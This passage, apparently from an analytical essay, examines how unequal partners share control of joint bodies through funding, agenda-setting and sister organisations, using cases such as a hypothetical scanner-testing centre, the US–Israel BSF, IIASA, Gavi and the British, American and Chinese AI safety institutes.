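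One weakness of the comparison with taxpayers is that citizens cannot lawfully stop paying tax because they dislike the budget, while a government can usually refuse to fund an international body. The contributors' case is strongest where payment is voluntary.

The argument that paying for a body justifies controlling it is weaker where the other partner contributes something that does not appear in the accounts. The ministry may supply patient records, access to hospitals and public trust. Without these, the tests funded by the company's 8 million would be much less useful. If payment is the basis for control, these contributions should count too, though the partners may disagree about what they are worth.

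### Pools, longer commitments and levies

The simplest remedy is to ban earmarks and pool all contributions. In the example, the board could then return to its preferred split of 6 million and 4 million. The company might respond by giving less, but the ministry could accept quite a large cut. If the board kept the 60:40 split, retesting would get more than 2 million as long as the company still gave more than 3 million, although the centre would do far fewer tests overall.

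The company might also demand something in return for giving up its earmark. By Graham and Serdaru's reasoning, a funder that loses control through earmarks has a reason to seek it through votes, so a ban on earmarks could lead to a dispute about votes. A funder that pays into a pool can also still hint that next year's payment depends on this year's decisions. Setting money aside for work that funders cannot stop would give partial protection. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes this for retesting by AI evaluators.

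Longer commitments deal more directly with the threat to stop paying. If the company promised four years of funding, the ministry's directors could oppose it in the first year without risking the next year's salaries. But they would have less freedom as renewal approached. The partners could reduce this problem by adding a year to the commitment every year, so that the centre always had several years' notice of a cut. Even then, the commitment would protect the centre only if it could be enforced, as the Green Climate Fund found with the American pledge. Governments often need their legislatures to approve the money each year, and a later legislature may refuse.

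A levy makes payment compulsory. UN members similarly owe assessed contributions, set by a scale based mainly on national income. Payers cannot choose what these contributions fund, as they can with voluntary ones, but they still argue over the scale. According to Druschke and Nievas, American pressure led to a ceiling on the largest contribution, and a minimum payment weighed heavily on very small economies. In 1989 the ten poorest members paid about 17 times as large a share of their GDP as the G7 did. A sharp cut in the minimum in 1998 greatly reduced that burden. Druschke and Nievas credit states' equal votes in the General Assembly, which gave poorer members the strength to press for reform.

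Compulsory payments can still arrive late or not at all. Many UN members have built up large arrears, even though a country that persistently fails to pay can lose its vote. Income from a levy on a commercial activity also rises and falls with that activity. The UN's Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, was meant to get most of its money from a 2 per cent share of certain carbon credits. When the price of those credits collapsed, the fund had to rely much more on voluntary donations.

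A government that governs a joint body with a company could charge a small fee on every scanner sold in its country and give the proceeds to the centre. The company would then have to leave that market to avoid paying. This would probably work better for a large country, as with any threat to a company's market access. The company might also pass the fee on to hospitals through higher prices.

### An endowment paid in equally

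An endowment goes further than the other remedies. The partners pay at the start and the body covers its costs from the investment income, so neither partner can threaten to withhold next year's contribution. The US–Israel Binational Science Foundation (BSF), which funds joint research by scientists from the two countries, has worked this way for decades.

The United States and Israel signed the agreement creating their joint science foundation on 27 September 1972, and it took effect the same day, according to the American treaty series. JTA's *U.S. Israel to Sign 60m Science Pact* reported just beforehand that each government would contribute $30 million. The endowment later reached $100 million, with equal contributions from both governments, according to Devex's profile of the foundation. Because Israel's economy was far smaller, equal payments took a much larger share of its national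 income.

The two countries also had equal seats on the board. A BSF slide presentation with figures up to 2005 describes five members from each country and a chair that alternated between the countries every year. The State Department nominated the American members, while the Israeli members came from government ministries and the science academy. But despite the equal payments and seats, the Israeli government controlled the endowment and, in practice, subsidised the foundation, whose only office was in Jerusalem.

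The BSF's main difficulty was inflation. Neither government had added to the endowment since 1984, and the foundation did not expect more soon. Measured in 1995 dollars, its annual income fell 28 per cent, from $13.3 million in 1995 to $9.6 million in 2005, while the cost of research rose. By then the BSF was studying whether it could raise money from donors in the United States. Relying on donations might have brought back the dependence that an endowment is supposed to prevent.

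The Israeli government did provide new money. Since 2012 the BSF has run a joint programme with the US National Science Foundation (NSF), in which the BSF pays the Israeli scientists from special government funds (BSF, 2022). Israel's Council for Higher Education budgeted 63 million shekels for the programme in the 2024 fiscal year, according to a BSF call for proposals (2025).

In this programme, the BSF supplies the extra money, but an NSF programme director decides which projects to fund. The NSF reviews joint proposals alongside its ordinary ones. *The NSF/BSF Program*, a guide for applicants, explains that the BSF has committed in advance to follow the NSF's decision. Israel may think this a good arrangement, since its scientists get American partners and the NSF does the reviewing. Still, the BSF's evenly split board has little say over which of these projects are funded.

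The BSF's grants were also subject to political limits, despite its endowment. The BSF could not fund work at Israeli institutions in the West Bank or the Golan Heights until the two governments lifted the geographic restrictions in 2020, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Binational Industrial Research & Development Foundation (BIRD)*.

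## Who sets the agenda

A partner with no extra votes and no earmarked money can still control a joint body if it chooses what the board votes on. Agenda-setting power is the ability to decide which proposals the board considers and in what form. It often belongs to whoever drafts the meeting papers, which in a small organisation may be one partner's staff.

### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed referendums in which a public body proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fall-back set by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget. Nobody else can make a proposal, so voters cannot insist on the budget they prefer.

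Suppose the scanner centre's board now has nine directors: four from the company, four from the ministry and one independent. The centre can run ten tests a year, and the board decides how many go to the company's new models and how many to scanners already in hospitals. The company wants all ten tests for new models, the ministry wants two and the independent director wants four. Each side needs her vote for a majority. But only the company may propose a plan, and if the board rejects it, the status quo continues.

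The independent director prefers 4 tests of new models. If the status quo is 0, she will accept any plan up to 8, because 8 is no further from 4 than 0 is. The company therefore proposes 8 and wins five votes to four, although a plan for 4 would also have passed. If the status quo is 3, she will accept nothing above 5, so the company gets only 5.

| Tests of new models under the status quo | Most the independent director will accept | Company's proposal | Result |
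|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | none | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | none | 7 |

The worse the status quo is for the decisive voter, the more the proposer can get. Voters may therefore be better off if the proposer can spend some money without asking them, a result Romer and Rosenthal call "seemingly perverse." For example, if the founding agreement gave the company three tests by right, the outcome would be five tests instead of eight.

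Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the theory on school budgets in Oregon, though they were still developing the test when they published. School boards there needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal base, which depended on what the district had spent in 1916 and grew by 6 per cent a year. In many districts the base was zero. If the theory is right, those districts should have spent more than similar districts with a large base, because their voters faced a worse outcome if they rejected the budget.

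Their model covers a single vote, and the proposer knows exactly what each voter wants. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that further votes need not protect the voters. The proposer can make a series of proposals, each put to a vote against whatever the previous vote left in place. She gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, even though the voters look ahead and she cannot commit herself to later proposals. The result requires a condition on preferences that holds in many settings, including the division of a budget.

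In a small example, a chair and two members, A and B, divide 100 by majority vote, and the chair can make two proposals. The status quo gives the chair 40, A 25 and B 35. If the first proposal fails, the chair will use the second to match A's 25, keep 75 and leave B with nothing. The chair therefore first proposes 59 for herself, 40 for A and 1 for B, and B, who can foresee the alternative, votes for it. This division becomes the new status quo. B will now accept less than A would, so in the second round the chair matches B's 1, keeps 99 and leaves A with nothing.

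This tactic works only if a partner can be outvoted. If both partners have a veto, neither has to accept less than the status quo gives it.

### Keeping a matter off the table

When the status quo is 7 tests, the independent director would prefer any number between 1 and 7, but the company wants more than 7. No proposal can satisfy both, so the company makes none. The ministry's directors and the independent director have five votes between them for a cut to 4, but they cannot put the cut to a vote. This is gatekeeping, and outsiders may find it hard to detect because the board's voting record would show no disagreement.

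On the centre's original board, with four directors from each side, the company could have defeated the cut by voting against it. Gatekeeping therefore adds little to a veto. The right to propose still matters on such a board. If the status quo is 0 tests, the company could propose 4, and the ministry, which wants 2, would accept. If the ministry had the right to propose, it would propose 2, and the company would accept.

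### When the stronger partner can go ahead alone

A company can sometimes change the status quo. Suppose the centre currently gives new models three tests, but the company can stop sending it models and use its own laboratory instead. If the company does this and the board then rejects its plan, the centre will test no new models. The independent director, who would have accepted no more than five tests, will now accept up to eight, even though eight is much further from what she wants than the original three.

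Lloyd Gruber made this argument about international institutions in *Ruling the World* (2000), calling it "go-it-alone power". If strong states can set up a new arrangement among themselves, other states can no longer keep the status quo. They may join because staying out has become worse, even if they would have preferred no change. A government's decision to join is therefore weak evidence that the institution made it better off. The stronger partner benefits here from worsening the other side's alternative, whereas in the bargaining example it benefited from having a good alternative of its own.

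Members that join on these terms may later turn against the institution. Gruber gives this as one reason founders leave terms vague. His example is the European Monetary System, which linked its members' exchange rates but explicitly allowed periodic changes to them. The founders had reason to allow this, since the next government in their own country might oppose the system.

### Rules written by the funder

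Partnerships between charities offer some evidence of how agenda-setting works. Elbers and Schulpen compared the partnerships of three non-governmental organisations (NGOs) based in rich countries ("Northern NGOs") with organisations in Ghana, India and Nicaragua. The Northern NGOs wrote the rules of the partnerships alone, based on their own norms, values and beliefs. Differences between the three sets of rules mainly reflected differences in those beliefs.

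According to a summary by the research platform INCLUDE, the Northern NGOs exercised power in day-to-day dealings through these rules even more than through financial incentives. Each NGO used a similar set of rules for all its partnerships, which suggests that local partners had little influence over the rules. Informal rules were more flexible, but whether that helped a local partner depended on its negotiating ability and on the project officer who applied them.

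Similarly, Ashman's *Strengthening North-South Partnerships for Sustainable Development* compares four partnerships between American and African organisations and traces the remaining problems to the American side's internal systems for financial and management control. A funder may therefore dominate a partnership unintentionally by using its existing forms and procedures.

Banks, Bukenya and colleagues surveyed 458 NGOs in late 2022 for *Power and its discontents*, and both Northern and Southern respondents named the concentration of funding in the North as the main source of inequality. This need not contradict Elbers and Schulpen, since money may explain why one side gets to write the rules that shape what happens from day to day. Kinsbergen, Been and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Development Partnerships Unequal*, add that unspoken perceptions, including racial ones, help sustain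 the inequality.

The survey also suggests that Northern NGOs share control of individual programmes more readily than of general policy. Of the Northern organisations that described what they had done about programmes, 44 per cent said they designed them jointly with partners, and 12.5 per cent said they let partners lead. On policy, such as the rules for partnerships and reporting, only 15 per cent said they had moved towards equal decision-making, and 4 per cent said they let partners lead. A Southern NGO may therefore have a large say in designing a project but very little in how its partner chooses projects.

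Even the discussion about sharing power often began in the North. Nearly 70 per cent of the Northern NGOs surveyed said they had started it, compared with a third of Southern ones. Respondents chose whether to take part, and many came from four countries, so these figures may not be typical of NGOs in general.

On Think Tanks' *An Insider's Perspective into Equitable Think Tank Partnerships* (2024) describes a similar pattern in policy research. The writer had helped to run a network linking ODI, a British think tank, with think tanks in Africa, Asia and Latin America. ODI controlled the money, and the other members always saw it as a funder or client rather than a partner. The network's subject, how to get governments to use evidence, was not central to their work. He also says that when he asked Southern think tanks why they joined projects on fairer partnerships, they often said a funder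 had asked them to. This is one person's account, but he is criticising a network he helped to create.

### Research funders in rich and poorer countries

Research funders in poorer countries have their own budgets, so one might expect them to have more say than a charity that depends on grants. *Research for development* (2024), by UKCDR, a group of British government departments and research funders, draws on interviews with 13 representatives of funders in rich countries and 10 of funders in poorer ones.

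Funders in rich and poorer countries understood equity differently. Those in rich countries considered it important, but they mostly applied it to the researchers they funded and could not define equity between funders. Those in poorer countries seldom treated it as an issue within a single partnership. They saw unequal negotiations as part of an unequal research system, and some thought this could not be changed. A partnership that makes equity a goal may therefore be adopting the richer funders' idea of what needs fixing.

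Some funders in poorer countries said that richer partners had imposed research themes or arrived with ready-made rules. Others described genuine negotiation, and some had walked away from talks they considered unbalanced. A funder with its own budget and national mandate can probably walk away more easily than an NGO that depends on the other side for its salaries.

Funders also disagreed about whether both sides should pay. Some richer funders thought sharing the cost made partners more equal, but funders in poorer countries pointed out that this excluded those without money to contribute. One interviewee from a rich country doubted that equity was possible "when someone has money and the other doesn't".

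The study's sample was small, and separate research teams interviewed the two groups. UKCDR hired researchers from poorer countries to interview funders there, but it acknowledges that British funders' priorities shaped its questions, which makes the study an example of a richer partner setting the agenda.

### When staff write the proposals

In larger organisations, permanent staff often prepare the proposals. *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, a working paper by Malis, Rosendorff and Smith with voting figures from March 2026, models how a powerful state can influence such staff without giving them orders.

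The model has a dominant state, many smaller members and a secretariat that resembles the World Bank's staff. The secretariat assesses how much a project would help development and decides whether to recommend it. The members then support or oppose the project, and it goes ahead if those in favour hold at least half the votes. The secretariat cares only about getting projects approved. Preparing a proposal takes effort, and a defeat damages the secretariat's reputation.

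They therefore recommend a project only if it is likely enough to pass. For example, if they gain 10 from approval, lose 2 by preparing the project and lose another 6 if it is defeated, they need at least a 50 per cent chance of success. A project that the dominant state likes needs less support from everyone else, as the table shows.

| Dominant state's share of votes | Share of other members' votes needed if it supports the project | Share needed if it opposes the project |
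|---|---|---|
| 16% | 40% | 60% |
| 30% | 29% | 71% |
| 40% | 17% | 83% |

The staff set a lower standard for projects that the dominant state favours and a higher one for those it dislikes. Malis and colleagues call this "shading" the recommendations. The staff can do this without sharing the state's political aims or receiving instructions from it.

Greater expertise reduces this bias. When the staff can judge a project accurately, members trust their assessment and will support a good project whatever the dominant state thinks, so the staff need that state's votes less. At first the dominant state may gain from better staff, because the staff recommend more projects, including some that it wants. Beyond a certain level of expertise, the state loses influence and may prefer to leave. If the staff judged perfectly, a state that dislikes at least half of all projects would gain nothing from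 membership.

This could explain why powerful states sometimes resist the professional independence of international staff, but the evidence is indirect. The American share of World Bank votes has fallen since the 1940s while the Bank's expertise has grown, which is consistent with the model. But other members also became richer over that period and could pay for more votes. The main version of the model also assumes that the dominant state cares only about politics, not development, although an appendix relaxes this assumption.

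Voting records are hard to interpret. Of more than 500 development loans put to a vote between January 1977 and April 1978, the United States opposed 10 and abstained on 17, and all 27 went through. The United States could not stop a loan by voting against it. It might have objected so rarely because staff had already dropped the projects it disliked, or because it was content with most projects.

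Malis and colleagues assume in their model that the dominant state cannot block a project alone, and they note that if it could, the staff would defer to it completely. This makes the model less hopeful for a body with two partners. At a scanner centre where the company has a veto, the staff would still need the company's consent even if the centre hired better engineers.

### Ways to share the agenda

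One remedy is to rotate the chair, if the chair controls what goes to a vote. Suppose the company and the ministry take turns proposing the nine-member board's yearly plan, and each plan stays in force until the board replaces it. Starting from 0 tests, the company gets 8 in the first year. The independent director, who prefers 4, will then accept anything from 0 to 8, so the ministry gets its preferred 2. The company's next plan can go no higher than 6, and the number of tests then alternates between 2 and 6. The average is the 4 that the independent director prefers, but such swings would make planning difficult.

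Rotating the chair may achieve little when each side has four directors and there is no independent one. Once a plan that suits the company is in force, the company's directors can vote against every change the ministry proposes. Rotation would help more if each plan expired at the end of the year. The US–Israel science foundation alternated its chair every year, but this gave neither side control over the joint programme in which the American science agency chooses the projects.

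A right to introduce proposals, or a reserved place on each agenda, directly addresses gatekeeping. With a status quo of 7, it would let the ministry propose a cut to 4 and win. But on a board where the company has a veto, it would guarantee only a discussion. The discussion may still be worthwhile because the company would have to oppose the cut openly.

There is little evidence that these rights work in joint bodies. Romer and Rosenthal thought that competition to make proposals might weaken the proposer's monopoly, but left open whether it would end it completely. They also noted that drafting an alternative can be expensive. A ministry with no engineers may have the right to propose a test plan but be unable to write one, so the centre might need to pay for independent technical staff to help the ministry.

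Partners can also agree on priorities before anyone pledges money. UKCDR recommends involving all partners early in planning and writing clear terms of reference at the start. Its main example is the Belmont Forum, a group of research funders founded in 2009. The members choose themes together, and each then pays for the researchers it is allowed to fund. By 2024 the forum had run 22 calls for proposals and supported 181 projects, so the method can work on a large scale, but these figures don't show whether it served poorer members' priorities any better. A richer member can still pay for more of the research on whichever theme the group chooses.

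Another remedy, suggested by the table of test plans, is to write a better fall-back into the founding agreement. If the centre automatically gave four tests to new models whenever the board failed to agree, the company could not get more than 4, even with sole control of the agenda. Romer and Rosenthal similarly argued that a fall-back above zero would control public spending better than making agencies justify their whole budgets from scratch. This remedy has the weakness that Gruber identified, because the fall-back protects the ministry only if the company cannot undermine it, for instance by withholding its new scanners.

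INCLUDE's summary advises changing several rules at once, because the rules reinforce one another. A ministry that won the right to put proposals on the agenda might gain little if the company still decided which proposals were technically acceptable.

### The case for a strong partner's lead

Letting only one party make proposals saves time. Romer and Rosenthal were troubled by the proposer's power, but accepted that a controlled agenda always produces a decision and keeps the effort of reaching one low. When anyone can make proposals, there may be no plan that beats all the others, so a board could keep replacing one plan with another.

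Weaker members may benefit from giving a powerful one more influence. In the model by Malis and colleagues, a dominant state with very few votes does little to help a project pass, so the staff recommend fewer projects. The other members can gain by giving it more votes, but beyond some point the staff recommend too many projects that serve only the dominant state.

The stronger partner may also know more, as the scanner company's engineers do about their own machines and as whoever designs a joint test of an AI model may. Some discussions of unequal power might never have happened if Northern NGOs had waited for their partners to raise the subject.

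These are good reasons to let the stronger partner write the first draft, but they do not justify stopping others from amending it. In the scanner example, the company could use its technical knowledge to prepare a plan for 8 tests, and the independent director could then move to reduce the number to 4. The board would still have a competent plan, and the extra vote would take a few minutes. If the company could no longer expect to get its way, it might put less effort into its drafts or send fewer scanners.

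## Parallel sister organisations

Partners that keep arguing over who drafts the plan can each run their own organisation. In the scanner example, the ministry and the company would each have a testing laboratory in their own country, under an agreement to use the same tests and exchange results. Neither could outvote the other, since they would have no common board. But the company's laboratory would probably still have most of the engineers and all of the newest scanners.

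### Why partners build two bodies

Tax law is a common reason for creating a sister organisation. Donors can often deduct a gift only if it goes to a charity in their own country, so an international organisation may need an American body to collect American donations. A government may also be unable to give a foreign board powers, such as licensing scanners, that its own law reserves for a public agency.

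Diplomacy can rule out a joint body or change its legal form. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) describes how this happened at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna founded in 1972 by organisations from twelve countries on both sides of the Cold War. The United States and West Germany would not sign an intergovernmental agreement that included East Germany, which they did not then recognise.

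The founders therefore made IIASA non-governmental. It was a single institute, but it depended on separate national member organisations, such as science academies, through which countries joined. Each country's government supplied the money. Raiffa, IIASA's first director, recalled that American funds went from the National Science Foundation, a government agency, to the National Academy of Sciences, which was outside the government.

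Secrecy is harder to work around. Since April 2024, an American nuclear agency and the national laboratories have tested, in a Top Secret setting, whether Anthropic's AI models could help spread nuclear weapons, according to Asia Society's 2026 analysis *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. A joint board with foreign directors could hardly supervise that work. Two separate bodies can each keep their own secrets and share what they choose. IIASA instead did no confidential research, which also gave spies less reason to join it.

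### What ties the sisters together, and how the ties fail

Most pairs of sister organisations begin with a memorandum, which typically states intentions without creating legal duties. Overlapping boards create a stronger tie, because a director who sits on both can stop one organisation from contradicting the other. But if the richer organisation appoints and pays that director, it may prevail on both boards.

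A common method lets each laboratory rely on the other's results without repeating every test. The laboratory with more engineers will usually write the method, and the other will then miss any faults the method doesn't cover. For example, if the company's method doesn't test for a fault that appears only in hot climates, both laboratories will pass a scanner that an independent test might have failed.

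Exchanging staff can help if the ministry's engineers learn enough to write their own tests. But the best of them may prefer to stay with the richer organisation. Czechoslovakia's government similarly feared that good researchers at IIASA would defect to the West.

Agreements to share results usually let each body decide what it may release, so the sister that runs most of the tests decides most of what the other learns. Their roles can also diverge, since each answers to its own government or owner, and a new minister can change one sister's job despite a memorandum between them. They may also be mismatched from the start, as when a government laboratory is paired with a group of university researchers who have no authority to carry out what the two agree.

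### Gavi's move to a single board

Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poorer countries, started with four boards, according to the Center for Global Development's *My Board Has More Stakeholders Than Yours!* (2012). Its founders, who included donors, recipients, companies and public agencies, served on these boards in different ways. One board belonged to a separate fund based in the United States. In such an arrangement, a poorer country can have a seat on one board while another board makes the decision it cares about.

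In 2008 a single board replaced the four. It had 28 members, and constituencies such as donors, recipients and NGOs elected two-thirds of them. Sitting on the same board as donors probably gave recipients a better view of decisions about money.

The merger also made conflicts of interest harder to ignore. The World Bank had a seat on Gavi's board and received Gavi funding. Its lawyers advised against having both, so it kept the seat and gave up the funding. A poor country that needs vaccines could not easily give up Gavi's support, so a strict rule against such conflicts would be hardest on the members with the fewest alternatives.

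Other partnerships with large mixed boards have had trouble too. *Governance of New Global Partnerships* (Bezanson and Isenman, 2012) examined independent evaluations of eleven of them, including Gavi, along with earlier comparative reviews. A 2004 World Bank review of 26 partnerships found that developing countries had too little voice and that decisions were slow and costly. A second review in 2011, covering 17 more, found that developing countries had gained more of a voice, but that the boards were still weak overall and spent too much time on details that belonged to managers. Even with seats on a single board, weaker partners may spend meetings on details while someone else sets the strategy.

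### Twins with the same dominant member

The IMF and the World Bank came out of the same conference in 1944, but they are separate legal bodies, each with its own founding treaty and board of governors. *The Bretton Woods twins*, by the Bretton Woods Project, a group critical of both, describes how they divide their work. Under a 1989 agreement, the Bank leads on reforms to particular sectors and the structure of an economy, and the Fund leads on macroeconomic policy. A 2007 plan added more information sharing and joint work on individual countries.

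The United States can veto key changes at both the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, though it cannot veto ordinary loans. By convention, an American leads the Bank and a European leads the Fund. A poorer member that loses an argument at one will find the same large shareholders at the other. Their legal separation therefore does little to check the dominant member or to give a borrower an alternative when one lender's terms are too harsh.

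In 2020 the IMF's independent evaluation office found that the IMF's collaboration with the World Bank was "broad, but uneven", with few examples of deep joint work. Yet the two mostly gave countries similar advice because their economists analysed problems in similar ways, which shows that a shared method can align organisations even when their formal coordination is poor.

The Bretton Woods Project fears that closer cooperation between the World Bank and the IMF could harm borrowers unless somebody first reviews how well the two institutions' policies have worked. Borrowers would also suffer if the two gave them contradictory instructions, which the 1989 agreement was meant to prevent. A lender with different owners would give borrowers more choice. The New Development Bank, set up by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, is one attempt to create such a lender.

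### One institute for East and West

IIASA's founders worked hard to balance its two main members. The American and Soviet negotiators agreed in 1969 that a Soviet would chair the governing council and an American would be director. Each superpower would pay a third of the dues, and the other members would split the remaining third equally. According to Raiffa, the Americans had not expected the Soviet Union to match their contribution, but it did, in convertible currency.

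The negotiators also considered basing dues on ability to pay. Poland and East Germany would have saved money under that formula, but they preferred equal payments, which they considered simpler and more stable. East Germany insisted on paying as much as West Germany, and Bulgaria ended up paying as much as Japan. Poorer members may accept high dues if paying them secures equal standing.

A 1971 draft required council decisions to have the support of three-quarters of the founding members. Five of the twelve founders came from the Soviet bloc and seven from the West or Japan, so each side could block the other. But Raiffa knew of only one real vote, on where to put the institute, and members settled everything else by talking until all could agree.

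Daily control was less equal. At first, every cheque signed by Raiffa, the American director, also needed the signature of his Soviet deputy, who was often in Moscow. Raiffa got around this with $300,000 from the Ford Foundation, an American charity, which he spent without prior approval. He then asked the council to refill the fund. It could have refused, but it always agreed.

The director also chose the researchers. The Soviets wanted a say over who came from their country, and after about six months of argument they agreed to submit lists of candidates. If Raiffa liked nobody on a list, the Soviets could add more names. By the end of his three-year term, he was no longer limited to the lists.

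#### What happened when the United States withdrew

The Reagan administration stopped funding IIASA in stages. In 1981 it proposed halving the budget of the office that paid the American dues, and the National Science Foundation chose to cut IIASA, citing other priorities, poor research and a lack of Soviet reciprocity. Congress restored the money for 1982. The administration removed it again from the next budget and added national security to its reasons. In March 1982 the president's science adviser confirmed the withdrawal and mentioned martial law in Poland.

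The National Academy of Sciences left at the end of 1982, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private body near Boston, took over the American membership on 1 January 1983. It raised $1.15 million, or 57 per cent of what it owed. The Soviet member paid $1.92 million, the same as the year before. Britain's Royal Society also left, and no British replacement could find the money. Soviet leaders decided to withdraw too, but the council's chairman, Jermen Gvishiani, organised enough support in Moscow to reverse the decision.

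McDonald says IIASA survived partly because it had more than two members. Its non-governmental form also helped, because a private academy could take a seat that the American government no longer wanted to fund. If the institute had belonged to just two governments, one budget decision in Washington might have closed it.

But being patient had disadvantages for the other members. From the mid-1980s the American government would consider paying for particular projects, after security reviews that took more than a year. A grant record on Grantome, a database of research awards, shows a recommended $455,000 for named IIASA projects, which the State Department cleared in March 1988. Other members also wanted to pay less and choose their favourite projects. In 1987 the council cut the official scale of dues to match what members were paying. By then the American member was contributing about half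 of what it owed.

President George H. W. Bush decided in late 1989 to rejoin IIASA fully, with conditions. His government would not pay ordinary dues, and it wanted research on global environmental change and on economic reform in former communist countries. Another National Science Foundation grant text on Grantome describes his decision as redirecting IIASA's research towards American concerns. The council adopted a ten-year plan centred on those two subjects in June 1991. Full government funding resumed in 1992, according to *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' short history of its role.

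It is partly true that the United States got more influence by leaving the institute than the Soviet Union got by paying. But other members also wanted to study global change, and the institute needed a new purpose anyway after the Cold War ended. Japan pressed for work on technology, and the former communist countries for work on economic change.

#### The academies' arms control committees

IIASA's founders agreed early to avoid military subjects. American and Soviet scientists discussed these subjects through paired committees instead. The US National Academy of Sciences set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control in 1980, and from 1981 the committee met regularly with a counterpart group from the Soviet Academy of Sciences. These meetings continued after the US academy left IIASA.

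The committees had no joint institute, director or staff. Each side could consult its own government in private and decide what to tell the other. This made the arrangement easy to maintain through a political crisis, but neither side could control what the other did between meetings. IIASA's researchers could build a model together over several years, whereas the committees mainly exchanged ideas. A joint institute was probably never a realistic alternative for subjects that involved military secrets.

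The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing are a similar pair. They have held twelve rounds of talks on AI since 2019, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay. They produced a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, so neither had to adopt the other's. Two private foundations, neither of them Chinese, fund the talks. This protects the talks from cuts by either government but leaves the Chinese side without control of the money.

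### The British and American AI institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first two national AI safety institutes at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum to pair the institutes, which would work towards a common approach to testing, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model, share information and explore staff exchanges. The institutes had similar jobs and began at the same time, so they were a much closer match than most sister organisations.

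The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. By December, the network of national institutes had also dropped "safety" from its name. The China Focus essay argues that the focus has shifted from a risk that countries share to an advantage that each wants to keep. But the British and American bodies dropped "safety" within months of each other, so their new names are weak evidence that they were drifting apart.

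Changes to CAISI's powers and leadership matter more. Asia Society reports that the White House pushed out CAISI's new head in April 2026, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order. Under that order, national security agencies lead a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models, with CAISI's help. Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

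The British institute had no vote on any of this. If American tests become classified, it will learn the results only when the US government agrees to share them, whatever the two governments intended in 2024. It also depends on models made by American companies, and in 2026 a US export-control order barred foreign nationals, including British testers, from accessing one of Anthropic's models.

Still, separation has partly protected the British institute, which kept its own staff, budget and mandate when the US government changed its policy. A joint institute might have lost its American money, as IIASA did, or had to stop publishing British findings as well as American ones.

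### Why China's counterpart is a network

China did not have a national AI safety institute when the United States was preparing to host the network's first meeting in November 2024. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, people involved in international AI policy told China that it would need one even to be considered for an invitation. Some Chinese experts who were worried about AI risks pressed their government to create one, and parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it.

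The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted during the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It links existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research centres under the industry ministry. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that forming a network meant the government did not have to choose one of these bodies over the others. The network also allowed China to join international discussions without imposing new safety requirements on its own developers.

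CnAISDA took its label from the British and American institutes, but it mostly represents China abroad and advises the government. It does not do those institutes' main work of testing models, although several of its members do. Canada, France and India have also spread the job among existing bodies. Singer and colleagues note that CnAISDA shares the first institutes' focus on catastrophic risks, which France and India did not mention when they announced their own institutes.

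The network's authority is unclear. Sheehan was told that the network, although not formally part of the government, comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency. He doubts whether the association has any power beyond that of its members. The China Focus essay adds that foreign researchers may find it hard to tell whether a Chinese partner is giving an independent view or the government's.

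An outsider that wants to work with CnAISDA may thus have to choose among its members. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, published by the think tank IAPS before CnAISDA existed, matched Chinese bodies to the work of the British and American institutes. It suggested a research academy under the industry ministry for evaluations, the Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research, and the national committee TC260 for standards. It also covered most of the institutions that later formed CnAISDA.

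### Finding a match for a US–China dialogue

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments announced that they would begin talks on AI. Sheehan argues that the right Chinese counterpart depends on the subject. The table lists some of his suggestions, along with drawbacks that he and Asia Society describe.

| Subject | Suggested Chinese counterpart | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
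| Mandatory tests and standards for advanced models | Cyberspace Administration of China | Little experience of technical talks with foreign officials |
| AI policy as a whole | National Development and Reform Commission | Unclear how well it coordinates other ministries |
| Where AI research is heading | Ministry of Science and Technology | Mostly indirect role in regulation |
| International rules | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Cannot direct the more powerful agencies |

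Sheehan finds that the people best placed to talk to Americans often lack power in the Chinese system, while powerful officials often have little experience of such talks or little interest in them. He admits that much of this is informed speculation, and that China will have its own views about whom to send and whom to meet.

Asia Society sees an "expertise-authority gap" on both sides. CAISI knows more about testing advanced models than any other part of the American government, but it cannot stop a company from releasing one. The American security agencies have more authority, but most know less about how to test models. If CAISI meets CnAISDA, it will be dealing with a network that does no testing and may have no power.

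Asia Society partly blames this gap for the failure of earlier AI talks between the two governments, which began in Geneva in May 2024 and ended after the American presidency changed. It says the main reason was that diplomats and White House staff ran the talks, rather than institutions with expertise and authority over advanced models. But Sheehan's list of the Chinese delegation includes the internet regulator, the planning agency and the science and industry ministries. Better-matched officials might not have saved the talks, because the new administration wanted a different policy.

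Even well-matched testers could distrust each other. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, and officials in Washington may see this as an attempt to get American technology. CAISI is an awkward partner for China because it has published critical assessments of Chinese models. One of CnAISDA's leading members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist.

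Asia Society expects the dialogue to push China towards giving a few of CnAISDA's members more power to test models. That would make it easier to find a counterpart, but China would again be reshaping its institutions to suit a foreign partner.

### When two bodies protect the weaker partner better

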